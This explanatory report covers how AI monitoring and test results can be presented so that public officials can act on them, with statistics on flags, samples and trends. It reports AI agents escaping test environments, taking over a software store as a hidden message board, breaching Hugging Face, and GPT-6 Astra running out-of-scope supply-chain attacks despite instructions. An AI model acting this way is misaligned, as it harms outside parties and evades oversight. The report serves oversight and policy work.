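# Governance-legible evidence: making AI monitoring results usable by public officials without technical training

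## What is governance-legible evidence, and who needs it?

Governance-legible evidence consists of technical findings about an artificial intelligence (AI) system, presented so that a public official without technical training can understand them, judge their reliability and act on them. Developers and independent testers examine AI systems before release, and the organisations that run the systems monitor them afterwards. Both produce large amounts of data that engineers can read but most officials cannot. Officials still have to use that data to decide whether to change a law, open an investigation, respond to an emergency, keep a system running or buy one. "Governance-legible" is a working term that no statute, standard or widely cited paper appears to define, although a few related ideas come close.

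For example, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 California law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to the statute's text as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.

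Suppose, as an invented example, that an official receives such a report on a Monday. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision) got out of a test inside the company, entered a warehouse's network and restarted machinery there, injuring a worker. The company's monitoring software has since flagged 212 other sessions as similar, and engineers have confirmed nine. By Friday the official has to recommend whether the office should warn other businesses, press the company for more information, or take no further action. The engineers may have checked all 212 sessions and dismissed 203, or they may have read only nine so far. The report would contain everything on the statutory list in either case, but the right recommendation would probably differ.

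### The basic terms

The 212 and the nine are monitoring output, which is anything produced by measuring an AI system, including logs, alerts, scores, trends and incident records. Each session should have left a trace, a step-by-step record of what the system read, wrote and did during one task. A flag is an alert that a monitor, often another program, raises when an interaction looks suspicious by the monitor's criteria. The gap between 212 and nine matters because flags may be wrong.

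An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually before release. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), says evaluations usually test a system's capabilities, alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) and safeguards, and it includes policymakers and regulators among the readers of the results. Developers publish many results in a system card, which accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that developers may also use a system card to publish the transparency report required by California's SB 53. Large developers must include in that report a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and a description of any third-party involvement.

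### Legibility, transparency and explainability

Transparency means that the data is available. If the company sent all 212 traces, the case would be far more transparent, but the official would be little better off by Friday. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a technical preprint on AI systems that display their evidence, advises organisations to treat the existence of records as necessary for accountability but never as proof of it, because a system that produces records and signatures can look accountable without being so. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, similarly argue that readers cannot turn a test score into a claim they can act on unless they can see what the test measured, under what assumptions, and how to interpret the result.

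Evidence can also be legible when evaluators cannot disclose everything. ISED Canada recommends that evaluators withhold test material that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards, and instead describe how they built and validated the test. An official can use that description without seeing the questions.

Explainability concerns why a model gave a particular output. In the warehouse case, an explanation might show that the agent mistook the outside network for part of its test. Engineers would need to know this to fix the fault, but the official still wouldn't know how often the fault occurs or whether nine is the full count. Conversely, an agency head who learns that a system wrongly rejects one application in ten has good reason to suspend it, even if nobody yet knows why it does so.

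The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legible" critically, to describe the simplifications that states impose on a society in order to administer it. His criticism applies to a brief for an official as much as to a land register, because every simplification omits something and the reader may not know what. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026), a preprint on institutional design that draws on Scott, distinguishes two things an outsider might want to know about an institution, whether it followed the specified procedure and whether its decision was wise. Automatic checks are well suited to the first, but judging the second requires recorded reasons, adversarial review and examining the outcome.

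The closest existing term is "governance evidence". *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a preprint on automated decision systems, distinguishes it from compliance evidence, which shows that someone followed a process. Governance evidence lets a reviewer determine whether the process was adequate to the risks. To qualify, a record must date from the time of the decision and allow reconstruction and evaluation. These conditions don't require the record to be understandable to a non-specialist, so a log file could meet all of them and still be unintelligible to anyone without an engineering background.

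### What there is to monitor

People who monitor AI systems do not yet share a settled vocabulary. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) proposes six categories of monitoring, based on three workshops and 87 papers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States standards agency, published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The paper defines monitoring as any measurement of a system after it has entered at least partial working operation, which excludes evaluations before release. Each category has a plain question attached. The examples below are invented, and all concern a state office that pays benefits.

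| Category | NIST's question | What it might look like in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | After a rule change in July, the office's chatbot goes on quoting last year's income limit. |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | The translation tool fails on Monday mornings, when most people call. |
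| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Caseworkers accept the suggested decision almost every time without opening the file. |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | An applicant hides instructions in an uploaded document, and the assistant reveals another person's details. |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | The vendor keeps chat records longer than privacy law allows. |
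| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Across the state, more rural applicants abandon their claims, though no single case looks wrong. |

Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. The leaked details in the security row, for example, would also be a compliance problem. They also found that security took up a larger share of the published literature than of the workshop discussions, where participants, including staff from federal agencies, talked proportionally more about human factors. An official briefed only from published papers might therefore hear much more about attackers than about caseworkers who have stopped checking. Trusted tools and methods are still scarce for many of these problems. One workshop participant asked a more basic question, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

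### Who has to decide, and what

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), a preprint on managing AI within organisations, argues that the goal of governance is confidence in a decision given the evidence, and that measuring a system's properties is only a means to that goal. On that view, the same monitoring output can be enough for one official and useless to another because they face different decisions.

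Legislators need evidence to decide whether to change a rule. In California, the open question in autumn 2026 is which incidents developers must report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that SB 53 covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", and that advocates of tighter rules want a lower threshold that would include events such as the recent ones in which AI agents left their test environments and attacked other companies. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to expand the reporting requirement. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the recommendations he released on 18 November, which would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but are not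 yet law. A count, across companies, of events below the current threshold, with some indication of how serious they were, would help a legislator weigh these proposals more than a single trace would.

A legislature that waits for such a count may leave people exposed to serious harm, while one that acts early may entrench rules that do not work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. They read SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma by generating evidence, with companies disclosing what they do about risk and public bodies verifying it. OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* suggests that better evaluation could lead to faster and more confident policy decisions. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how officials will behave, and the roadmap's argument assumes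 that evaluations reach them in a form they can use.

A regulator decides whether to investigate a company or restrict what it sells. Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can seek civil penalties, as Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* notes. Regulators need to know whether a particular firm's claims about a particular model hold up, which is a narrower and more adversarial question than the legislator's. A system card published months earlier may not answer it. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) points out that evaluation after deployment is so scarce that there is little evidence on whether safeguards and tests designed before release still hold once people are using the model.

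The emergency office decides whether to respond, and it has the least time. According to Brookings, developers have fifteen days to report, or twenty-four hours if there is an imminent public threat. The office may also have to brief others. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law allows it to pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and exempts those reports from the state's public records act. The exemption protects trade secrets and public safety, but it probably also prevents outside experts from reading a report and pointing out what the first reader missed.

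An agency head deciding whether to keep using an algorithm needs flags about the algorithm itself, such as a rise in the share of its warnings that caseworkers later overturn. These are easy to confuse with the flags an algorithm raises about citizens' files. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* describes older public-sector algorithms that did the latter, flagging risks or ranking options for officials, who kept visible authority over the outcome. The agency head also has to revisit the decision, because evidence is "perishable", as *The AI Evaluability Gap* puts it, and last year's test may be a poor guide to a system that its vendor has since updated.

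Procurement officers often have little more than the seller's own figures when deciding whether to buy. For defence, the Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, calls for benchmarks that check whether a model meets the standards of the particular mission it is bought for. In a law article, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) observe that buyers and users often rely on static benchmarks, internal demonstrations or short trials, which reveal little about performance in real use. They argue that existing American law on performance measurement and procurement already gives agencies the authority to demand continuing evaluation. If they are right, an officer can write this demand into the contract without waiting for new legislation.

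### Six stages from data to decision

It helps to divide the path from a monitor's log to an official's decision into six stages, because problems at different stages need different remedies. No standard prescribes this division. In the warehouse case, the stages would be as follows.

1. Capture: software records what the system does. If the company kept no traces of the 212 sessions, no later stage can supply them.
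2. Standardise: someone puts records from different teams or companies into the same fields and definitions, so that a "session" in one count is a "session" in the next.
3. Analyse: analysts turn the records into findings. They work out how many sessions the monitor examined to produce 212 flags, how many of those flags the engineers checked, and how uncertain the resulting figures are.
4. Interpret: someone with the right expertise says what the findings mean for the question at hand, for instance whether nine break-outs point to one badly configured test or to a tendency of the model.
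5. Present: an author puts the finding and its caveats into a form the official can use, such as a one-page brief, a chart, a risk level or an incident form.
6. Act: the official issues a warning, opens an inquiry, suspends a contract, or decides to do nothing and records the reason.

Reuel and colleagues have built working software for part of this path. Their platform gathers published test results for thousands of AI models and passes them through four steps, labelled ingest, standardise, compute signals and output. Standardising needs its own step because different sources may list the same model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and its results stay in unconnected records until someone maps these names to a single identity. The platform relies on results that other people have already captured, and it does not cover the work an official does after seeing the output on screen.

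In the California example, the developer controls every stage up to the short and plain statement. The official sees only the product of the fifth stage and cannot tell from it whether something went wrong at the first or the third. But officials can influence the early stages by saying in advance what they will need. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025), a talk by a fellow at the research institute RAND, advises test designers to start with the capabilities that would prompt a policymaker to act, and to present the results with a concrete account of the risk and policy suggestions. Similarly, an emergency office that wants an incident report to include how many of the 212 sessions the engineers checked has to ask for that number before the incident, so that the company keeps count during the checking.

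## Why can officials not act on raw monitoring data?

Suppose the company in the warehouse case sends the missing number, and the official learns that its engineers checked all 212 flagged sessions and confirmed nine. About 4% of the flags were right, but either a poor monitor or a very good one could produce that result, because the share of correct flags depends heavily on how rare the behaviour is. Many raw monitoring figures are correct but measure something slightly different from what the official wants to know, and working out the answer from them takes some arithmetic and a few extra figures.

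### Rare events

In a hypothetical example, a monitor checks one million sessions with an AI agent, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That produces 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), for a total of 10,094.

The monitor raised 10,094 flags, but only 95 of the flagged sessions were harmful, a precision of 0.94%. An official who hears that the monitor is "95% effective" may well conclude that about 9,600 of the flagged sessions were harmful, mistaking the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags for the share of flagged sessions that are harmful.

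To get the general formula, write *p* for the base rate, *s* for the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, and *f* for the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. Out of *N* sessions, *Np* are harmful and produce *Nps* correct flags. The remaining *N*(1 − *p*) are harmless and produce *N*(1 − *p*)*f* false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, *N* cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

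Here is the same monitor, with the same error rates, at five different base rates.

| Harmful sessions | Flags per million sessions | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,009 | about 10 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,094 | 95 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,940 | 950 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 19,400 | 9,500 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 104,000 | 95,000 | 91% |

A vendor could therefore demonstrate the monitor on a test set in which one session in ten is harmful, truthfully report a precision of 91%, and sell it to an agency where its precision will be below 1%.

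A better catch rate would not help much either. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful sessions, precision would rise only to 0.99%, whereas cutting false flags from 1% to 0.01% of harmless sessions would raise it to 49%. Overall accuracy is even less informative for rare events. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of sessions correctly, compared with 99.0% for the monitor in the illustration.

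A monitor with low precision can still be useful. In the illustration, a flagged session is about 94 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, so the flagged sessions are a sensible place to look. Engineers often add a second, more careful check that examines only those sessions. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 90 harmful sessions and 100 harmless ones, for a precision of 47%, but the system would miss ten harmful sessions instead of five. If both checks wrongly flagged the same harmless sessions, the gain in precision would be much smaller.

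*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step system that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers tested it on customcers' traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment (a trial in which a system normally runs on live traffic without its decisions taking effect). A first check that uses little computing power sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second check that uses more, and the full system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal.

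That 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all queries that the system refused. The precision, or share of refusals that were correct, could be almost anything. In a million queries, the system would refuse 500. If five of the million queries were truly dangerous and the system caught them all, 1% of its refusals were correct. If 250 were dangerous and it caught them all, half were correct. Even if every refusal was wrong, the system turned away at most about 0.05% of harmless queries. That helps a company decide whether customers will put up with the system, but an official can't use the figure to work out how many people are seeking help with weapons.

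To measure precision, the share of refused queries that were dangerous, somebody would have to read the queries and judge each one. In their review for NIST, Rao and colleagues cite research that found such verified answers are often late, costly or unavailable once a system is in use. This probably explains why flag rates are easier to find than precision.

### Small samples

When people do check, they usually check a sample. ISED Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly. The reader wants to know how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, for which ISED Canada gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

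The post doesn't name its method, but a standard formula, the Wilson interval, reproduces both ends. With *p̂* for the observed share (0.83), *n* for the number of cases (100) and *z* for a constant that sets the confidence level (1.96 for 95%), it is:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Introductory textbooks often teach a simpler version, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), which gives 76% to 90% here. It is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where safety results tend to lie. For a model that gets 100 out of 100, the simple version gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies there is no uncertainty, while Wilson's gives 96% to 100%.

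Suppose the engineers in the warehouse case have read only nine of the 212 flags so far and confirmed all nine. If they picked those nine at random, the formula gives an interval of 70% to 100%, so the official should expect around 150 or more real break-outs among the 212. But no formula can extend the result to the other 203 flags if the engineers started with the nine worst-looking sessions.

Now suppose a second model scores 87 on a test of 100 questions. ISED Canada warns that the second model might seem better when there is statistically no reason to think so. The Wilson interval for 87 is 79% to 92%, which overlaps the first model's almost entirely, but the proper test looks at the difference itself. If the two models have the same underlying ability, the best estimate of it is the pooled score of 85%, and the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is:

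$$\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 0.050$$

The observed gap of four points is 0.79 standard errors, and equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 43% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 6 points in favour of the first model to 14 points in favour of the second. A procurement officer who pays more for the second model because it scored 87 may therefore be paying for a difference due to chance. Detecting a true four-point gap with the conventional 80% probability would take about 1,250 questions per model.

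This test treats the two sets of questions as independent. If both models answered the same 100 questions, an analyst should compare them question by question, which can detect smaller differences. In the most favourable case for the second model, it answered correctly every question the first did, plus four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, all four questions would favour the same model, whichever it was, about one time in eight.

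Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is statistically significant. Suppose the scores were 79 and 91. The Wilson intervals are 70% to 86% and 84% to 95%, which overlap by about two points. Yet the gap is 2.4 standard errors, and equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. This happens because two independent errors rarely both reach their extremes in opposite directions. If each interval extends a distance *h* either side of its score, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2*h*. But independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the difference is already significant at about 1.4*h*. Intervals that don't overlap do indicate a difference, but when they overlap, someone has to do the significance test to find out.

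Even a correct confidence interval accounts only for chance in which questions were on the test. ISED Canada points out that a language model used to grade the answers may make systematic mistakes that push every score in the same direction. In that case, adding more questions would narrow the interval around the wrong value. Having people check some of the grades would reveal the problem.

### No alerts

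Officials can easily mistake a report of no incidents for a finding of safety. The reassurance it offers depends on how many cases someone examined, and can be estimated with a short calculation called the rule of three.

If an event has probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule finds the largest *p* for which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so:

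$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If evaluators run an agent 300 times and it never leaves its test environment, the true rate of break-outs could still be as high as 1%. Over a million sessions, that would mean up to 10,000 break-outs. To lower that upper limit to one in 10,000, the base rate in the earlier example, the evaluators would need 30,000 runs without a break-out.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent, that someone would have noticed a break-out, and that the test resembles real use. If the 300 runs were ten repeats each of 30 tasks, and the outcome depends mostly on the task, the effective number of runs is closer to 30 and the limit closer to 10%. If the monitor detects only half of all break-outs, the limit doubles. Rao and colleagues also note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

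The rule also shows why a claim such as "catches 95%" is hard to check. In the earlier illustration, the monitor left 989,906 sessions unflagged, five of them harmful. An auditor who read 1,000 of these at random would almost certainly find no harmful ones, yet by the rule of three, the unflagged sessions could still include nearly 3,000. Testers get around this by planting sessions they know to be harmful and counting how many the monitor flags. But the resulting catch rate describes the planted sessions, and real misuse may look different.

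Sometimes there are no alerts because nobody is checking for problems. One participant in the NIST workshops said many organisations do not monitor whether users of customised models break the terms of service. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may not report problems if reporting is burdensome or they don't know they can. An agency that has received no complaints about its benefits chatbot would want to know how many applicants saw the complaint form.

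### Rising and falling counts

Trends in a company's child safety reports can be hard to interpret. American technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. According to TechStory, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, submitted 947 reports in the first half of 2024. It submitted 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, 126,597 in the first half of 2026.

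Reports rose 79-fold from 2024 to 2025, which could understandably alarm a legislator. But TechStory also reported that ChatGPT's weekly users had roughly quadrupled, and that OpenAI attributed the rise partly to heavy investment in its capacity to review and act on such material. Reports also grew faster than the content they covered. The 947 reports in 2024 covered 3,252 pieces of content, while the 75,027 in 2025 covered 74,559. Counted by content, the rise is 23-fold, or roughly sixfold per user if the user figures cover the same period. OpenAI also says it may file several reports about one user or one image, so neither count is a count of offenders. These figures don't show how much of the remaining sixfold rise comes from better detection and how much from more abuse. The 2026 count rose by another 69%, and the page shows no user numbers or monitoring changes next to it.

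The symbols from the section on rare events help to separate the possible causes:

$$\text{flags} = N\,[\,sp + f(1-p)\,]$$

*N* rises when use grows, *s* or *f* changes when the monitor changes, and *p* changes when people or AI agents do harmful things more or less often. The table below continues the invented example. In each of its last three rows, the number of flags doubles from 10,094 to 20,188.

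| What changed | Sessions | Flags | Flags per 1,000 sessions | Harmful sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 10.1 | 100 | 0.94% |
| Use doubled | 2,000,000 | 20,188 | 10.1 | 200 | 0.94% |
| Monitor became more sensitive to harmless sessions | 1,000,000 | 20,188 | 20.2 | 100 | 0.47% |
| Harmful behaviour increased | 1,000,000 | 20,188 | 20.2 | 10,838 | 51% |

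An official who receives only the total number of flags can't tell a busier service from a hundredfold increase in harm. The number of sessions would help, because if the service is only busier, the rate of flags per session stays the same. Analysts can check whether the monitor or the behaviour changed by running the old version of the monitor on the new sessions, if the company has kept both. They can also read 100 randomly chosen flagged sessions. In the example, they would find about 51 harmful sessions if behaviour had changed, and most likely one or none if the monitor had changed.

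Officials can just as easily miss a real increase in harm. If the number of harmful sessions doubled from 100 to 200 and nothing else changed, flags would rise from 10,094 to 10,188, an increase of less than 1%, which is too small to notice on a chart.

Changing a monitor can substantially change its counts even when users behave the same way. Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates of 0.073%, 0.038%, 0.036% and 0.050% on customers' traffic for four versions of their system. On comparable traffic, replacing the first version with the second would cut refusals almost in half. They also compare their final 0.05% with the 0.38% in an earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which would be a fall of 87%. The fall is only about a third from the 0.073% they report for their own version of the previous system. The earlier paper measured the increase in refusals in a random sample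 of 5,000 conversations, so its 0.38% represents about 19 conversations, with a Wilson interval of roughly 0.24% to 0.59%. The new figure is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries, so part of the 87% fall may come from the change of unit.

Harmless behaviour can change too. When a university term starts and thousands of students ask about chemistry, false flags may rise even though the monitor and the number of harmful sessions have not changed. Some software is designed to detect such shifts in traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a test of shift detectors on four safety classifiers. The detectors detected 91.5% of the shifts and raised a false alarm on 5.6% of matched control streams in which nothing had changed. The false alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier. If one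 stream in 50 shifts, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

Incident counts drawn from public sources may also rise simply because more journalists are covering AI. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage".

### Alerts without an agreed response

An official can receive a correct, well-explained alert and still not know what to do. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan is when a monitor detects an anomaly, and they asked for "deviation thresholds", levels fixed in advance that would trigger a review or a correction. One also described recording the uncertainty in monitoring results as "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

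The two complaints are connected, because a threshold is ambiguous unless it accounts for uncertainty. Suppose, as another invented example, that an agency has promised to suspend its benefits algorithm if more than 5% of its decisions are wrong. Reviewers check 100 decisions and find seven errors, which gives a Wilson interval of 3% to 14%. The agency could suspend the system because the measured rate is above 5%, or keep it because the true rate may well be below 5%. Someone has to choose between these rules beforehand, and if the reviewers record only "7%" without the sample size, nobody can apply the choice later.

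OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows what can happen when people understand an alert reasonably well but have no rule for responding to it. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. According to its technical report on the incident, on 27 June a security tool detected agents systematically probing the internal network. Staff correctly traced the activity to agents that were using a software store as an improvised message board and as a route through the network, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents in a hacking test are expected to probe things, which may be why the activity didn't seem alarming.

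The agents had in fact taken administrator control of the software store the day before. They kept using it until it failed under the load on 4 July, and staff took it offline the next day after a new alert. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet about a month before the June alert. OpenAI's report adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant.

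OpenAI has since begun calling in staff at any hour for its most severe alerts, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Staff now have to justify continuing, whereas in June they had to justify stopping. This rule probably would have changed the outcome on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe. But it is practical only for a small class of alerts that are usually right. At half an hour per flag, checking the 10,094 flags in the first illustration would take about 5,000 hours, and nearly all the flags would be false.

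## What must a report say before an official can act on it?

To act on a test score or a count of flags, an official needs to know which decision it is relevant to and how much to trust it. Since 2025, researchers and government institutes have published guidance on reporting AI test results. Most of it covers planned evaluations, but a report on a month of monitoring needs mostly the same information.

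### RAND's three steps

Wei describes how RAND's evaluators work when their main audience is policymakers. They choose a capability to test, choose a method, and then present the result.

They choose the capability by asking whether demonstrating it would get policymakers to pay attention and act. Policymakers must care about the finding and be able to respond to it, either through an existing policy tool, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention, or through a promising new one. This may mean testing a capability that is not the most worrying in isolation. In the warehouse example, testing whether the agent can get from one company's network into another's would help the emergency office decide whether to warn other businesses. Testing how often the agent gives customers wrong answers might matter to more people, but the office couldn't act on the result.

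RAND's evaluators think of the test methods as a ladder, on which each step up resembles real use more closely but takes more money, time and expertise. The last column below, which is not from the talk, gives a question that each kind of test leaves open.

| Type of test | What happens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The model picks from a list of answers, as in a school exam. | Could it produce the answer without the list? |
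| Open-ended questions | The model writes its own answer. | Could it do the work that the answer describes? |
| Long-form tasks | The model works through the many steps of a complex task with little or no help. | Would a person get further with the model than without it? |
| Human uplift studies | Researchers measure how much access to a model improves people's performance, usually in a randomised trial. | Do the people and tasks in the trial resemble the real ones? |

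How strong the evidence must be depends on the decision. A strong multiple-choice result may justify paying for a trial, but it would be weak grounds for taking a product off the market. France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, recommends starting with lightweight tests to find out quickly whether there is anything to study in depth, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI). But NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

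Wei expects a policymaker to have perhaps a minute for a one-page summary. He complains that many evaluations produce a number with no indication of what it means, and recommends tying the number to a risk model, an account of how a capability could lead to real harm.

In an invented risk model for the warehouse case, tests show that an agent leaves its test environment in 2% of runs, or 200 times in 10,000. One in 20 of those break-outs reaches another company's network, and one in ten of those networks lets the agent control machinery, so an agent takes control of another company's machinery once in 10,000 runs. The 2% comes from tests, but the other two rates are estimates. If both were really three times as high, there would be nine such cases instead of one. An official can also use the model to see what each possible action could achieve. Isolating tests more strictly would reduce the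 200 break-outs, while warning businesses might make their machinery harder to reach.

Wei also recommends comparing results with fixed risk thresholds, because many small increases can add up unnoticed. If the success rate on a dangerous task rose three points with each of eight releases, from 10% to 34%, every report could truthfully describe a small increase over the previous model. A threshold of 25%, set before the first release, would prompt a decision at the fifth.

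### What the guidance requires

ISED Canada proposes that every evaluation report state at least the test's purpose, the situations it applies to, the method, the exact model or system and its settings, the limits of the result (including its statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest.

A test's intent matters because a sound test can still apply to the wrong situation. ISED Canada distinguishes between how a model performs in a single trial and how it performs when people ask for the same thing in hundreds of different ways, as someone trying to get round its safeguards might. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time. A user who asks once has a 1% chance of getting an answer. Someone who tries 300 differently worded versions has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent. An official worried about determined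 criminals would need the second figure. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* similarly recommends fitting a test to the setting where people will use the system.

The method section should let a reader judge whether the test measures what its name suggests. A high score on a medical exam, for instance, doesn't establish that a model can safely advise patients. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* gives policymakers a framework for checking which claims about a model the evidence supports. The report should also state conflicts of interest separately, because the evaluator may work for the developer or depend on it for money or access.

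How much detail a report should give depends on its reader, and ISED Canada distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, can receive more sensitive information under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings so that they can fix any weaknesses. An official who has only the public version can therefore reasonably ask whether a fuller one exists.

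The Canadian list has no separate item for the decision that the test is meant to inform. According to AISI, INESIA's guidance recommends that evaluators first work out who will use the results, for which decision, and which findings would change what that person does. This can save an official from commissioning a useless test. For example, if an agency has signed a five-year contract that it can't leave or amend, even an alarming score may change nothing until the contract ends.

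NAAIMES members agree that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, according to the areas of consensus AISI listed in February 2026. The network's guidance adds that the report should refer to that purpose. Fixing the purpose in advance makes it harder to run many tests and then build a story around the most striking result. But NAAIMES explicitly leaves interpreting results out of scope, so evaluators can follow the guidance and still give an official a number with no explanation of what it means.

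The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has drafted voluntary guidelines on automated benchmark tests (AI 800-2). They cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting results. CAISI has also produced a template for evaluation reports. ISED Canada points evaluators to this template and expects such templates to become more common, but warns that they must stay flexible because overly rigid formats could encourage gaming.

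| Guidance | Written mainly for | What it asks evaluators to do |
|---|---|---|
| RAND (Wei) | Evaluators who want to inform policy | Choose a finding that policymakers can act on, tie it to a risk model and thresholds, and point to possible responses |
| ISED Canada | Evaluators of all kinds | Report intent, method, configuration, limits and conflicts of interest |
| INESIA, as summarised by AISI | Evaluators short of time, computing power, access or expertise | Settle the decision, the audience and the results that would change the next step, and make limitations clear |
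| NAAIMES | Third-party evaluators running automated tests | State the purpose before testing and again in the report, and define what the test covers and excludes |
| CAISI's draft (NIST) | Organisations running automated benchmark tests | Define objectives, run the tests, then analyse and report the results |

A report that followed only the Canadian list or only the RAND list could leave out something the official needs. ISED Canada does not ask for policy options, and Wei does not mention confidence intervals or ask evaluators to declare conflicts of interest.

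### Test conditions

On 28 September 2026, AISI published results from a simulation involving GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI had begun releasing that month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none.

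AISI measured Astra's 29% attack rate in a simulation that touched no live systems, during a security exercise, and with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These filters are designed to block this kind of activity, so the rate for ordinary users should be much lower. A legislator who heard only "29%" might conclude that nearly a third of customers' sessions with Astra end in an attack, which the test doesn't show. AISI also noted that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation, which could have made the measured rate too high or too low. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state more clearly what was in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

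Switching off the classifiers was the right choice for a regulator who wants to know how much depends on OpenAI's safeguards, but a procurement officer buying the standard product needs a test with them on. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported a similar test condition to British officials when it covered an incident in AISI's own testing in July. It noted that neither model involved was commercially available in the configuration AISI tested.

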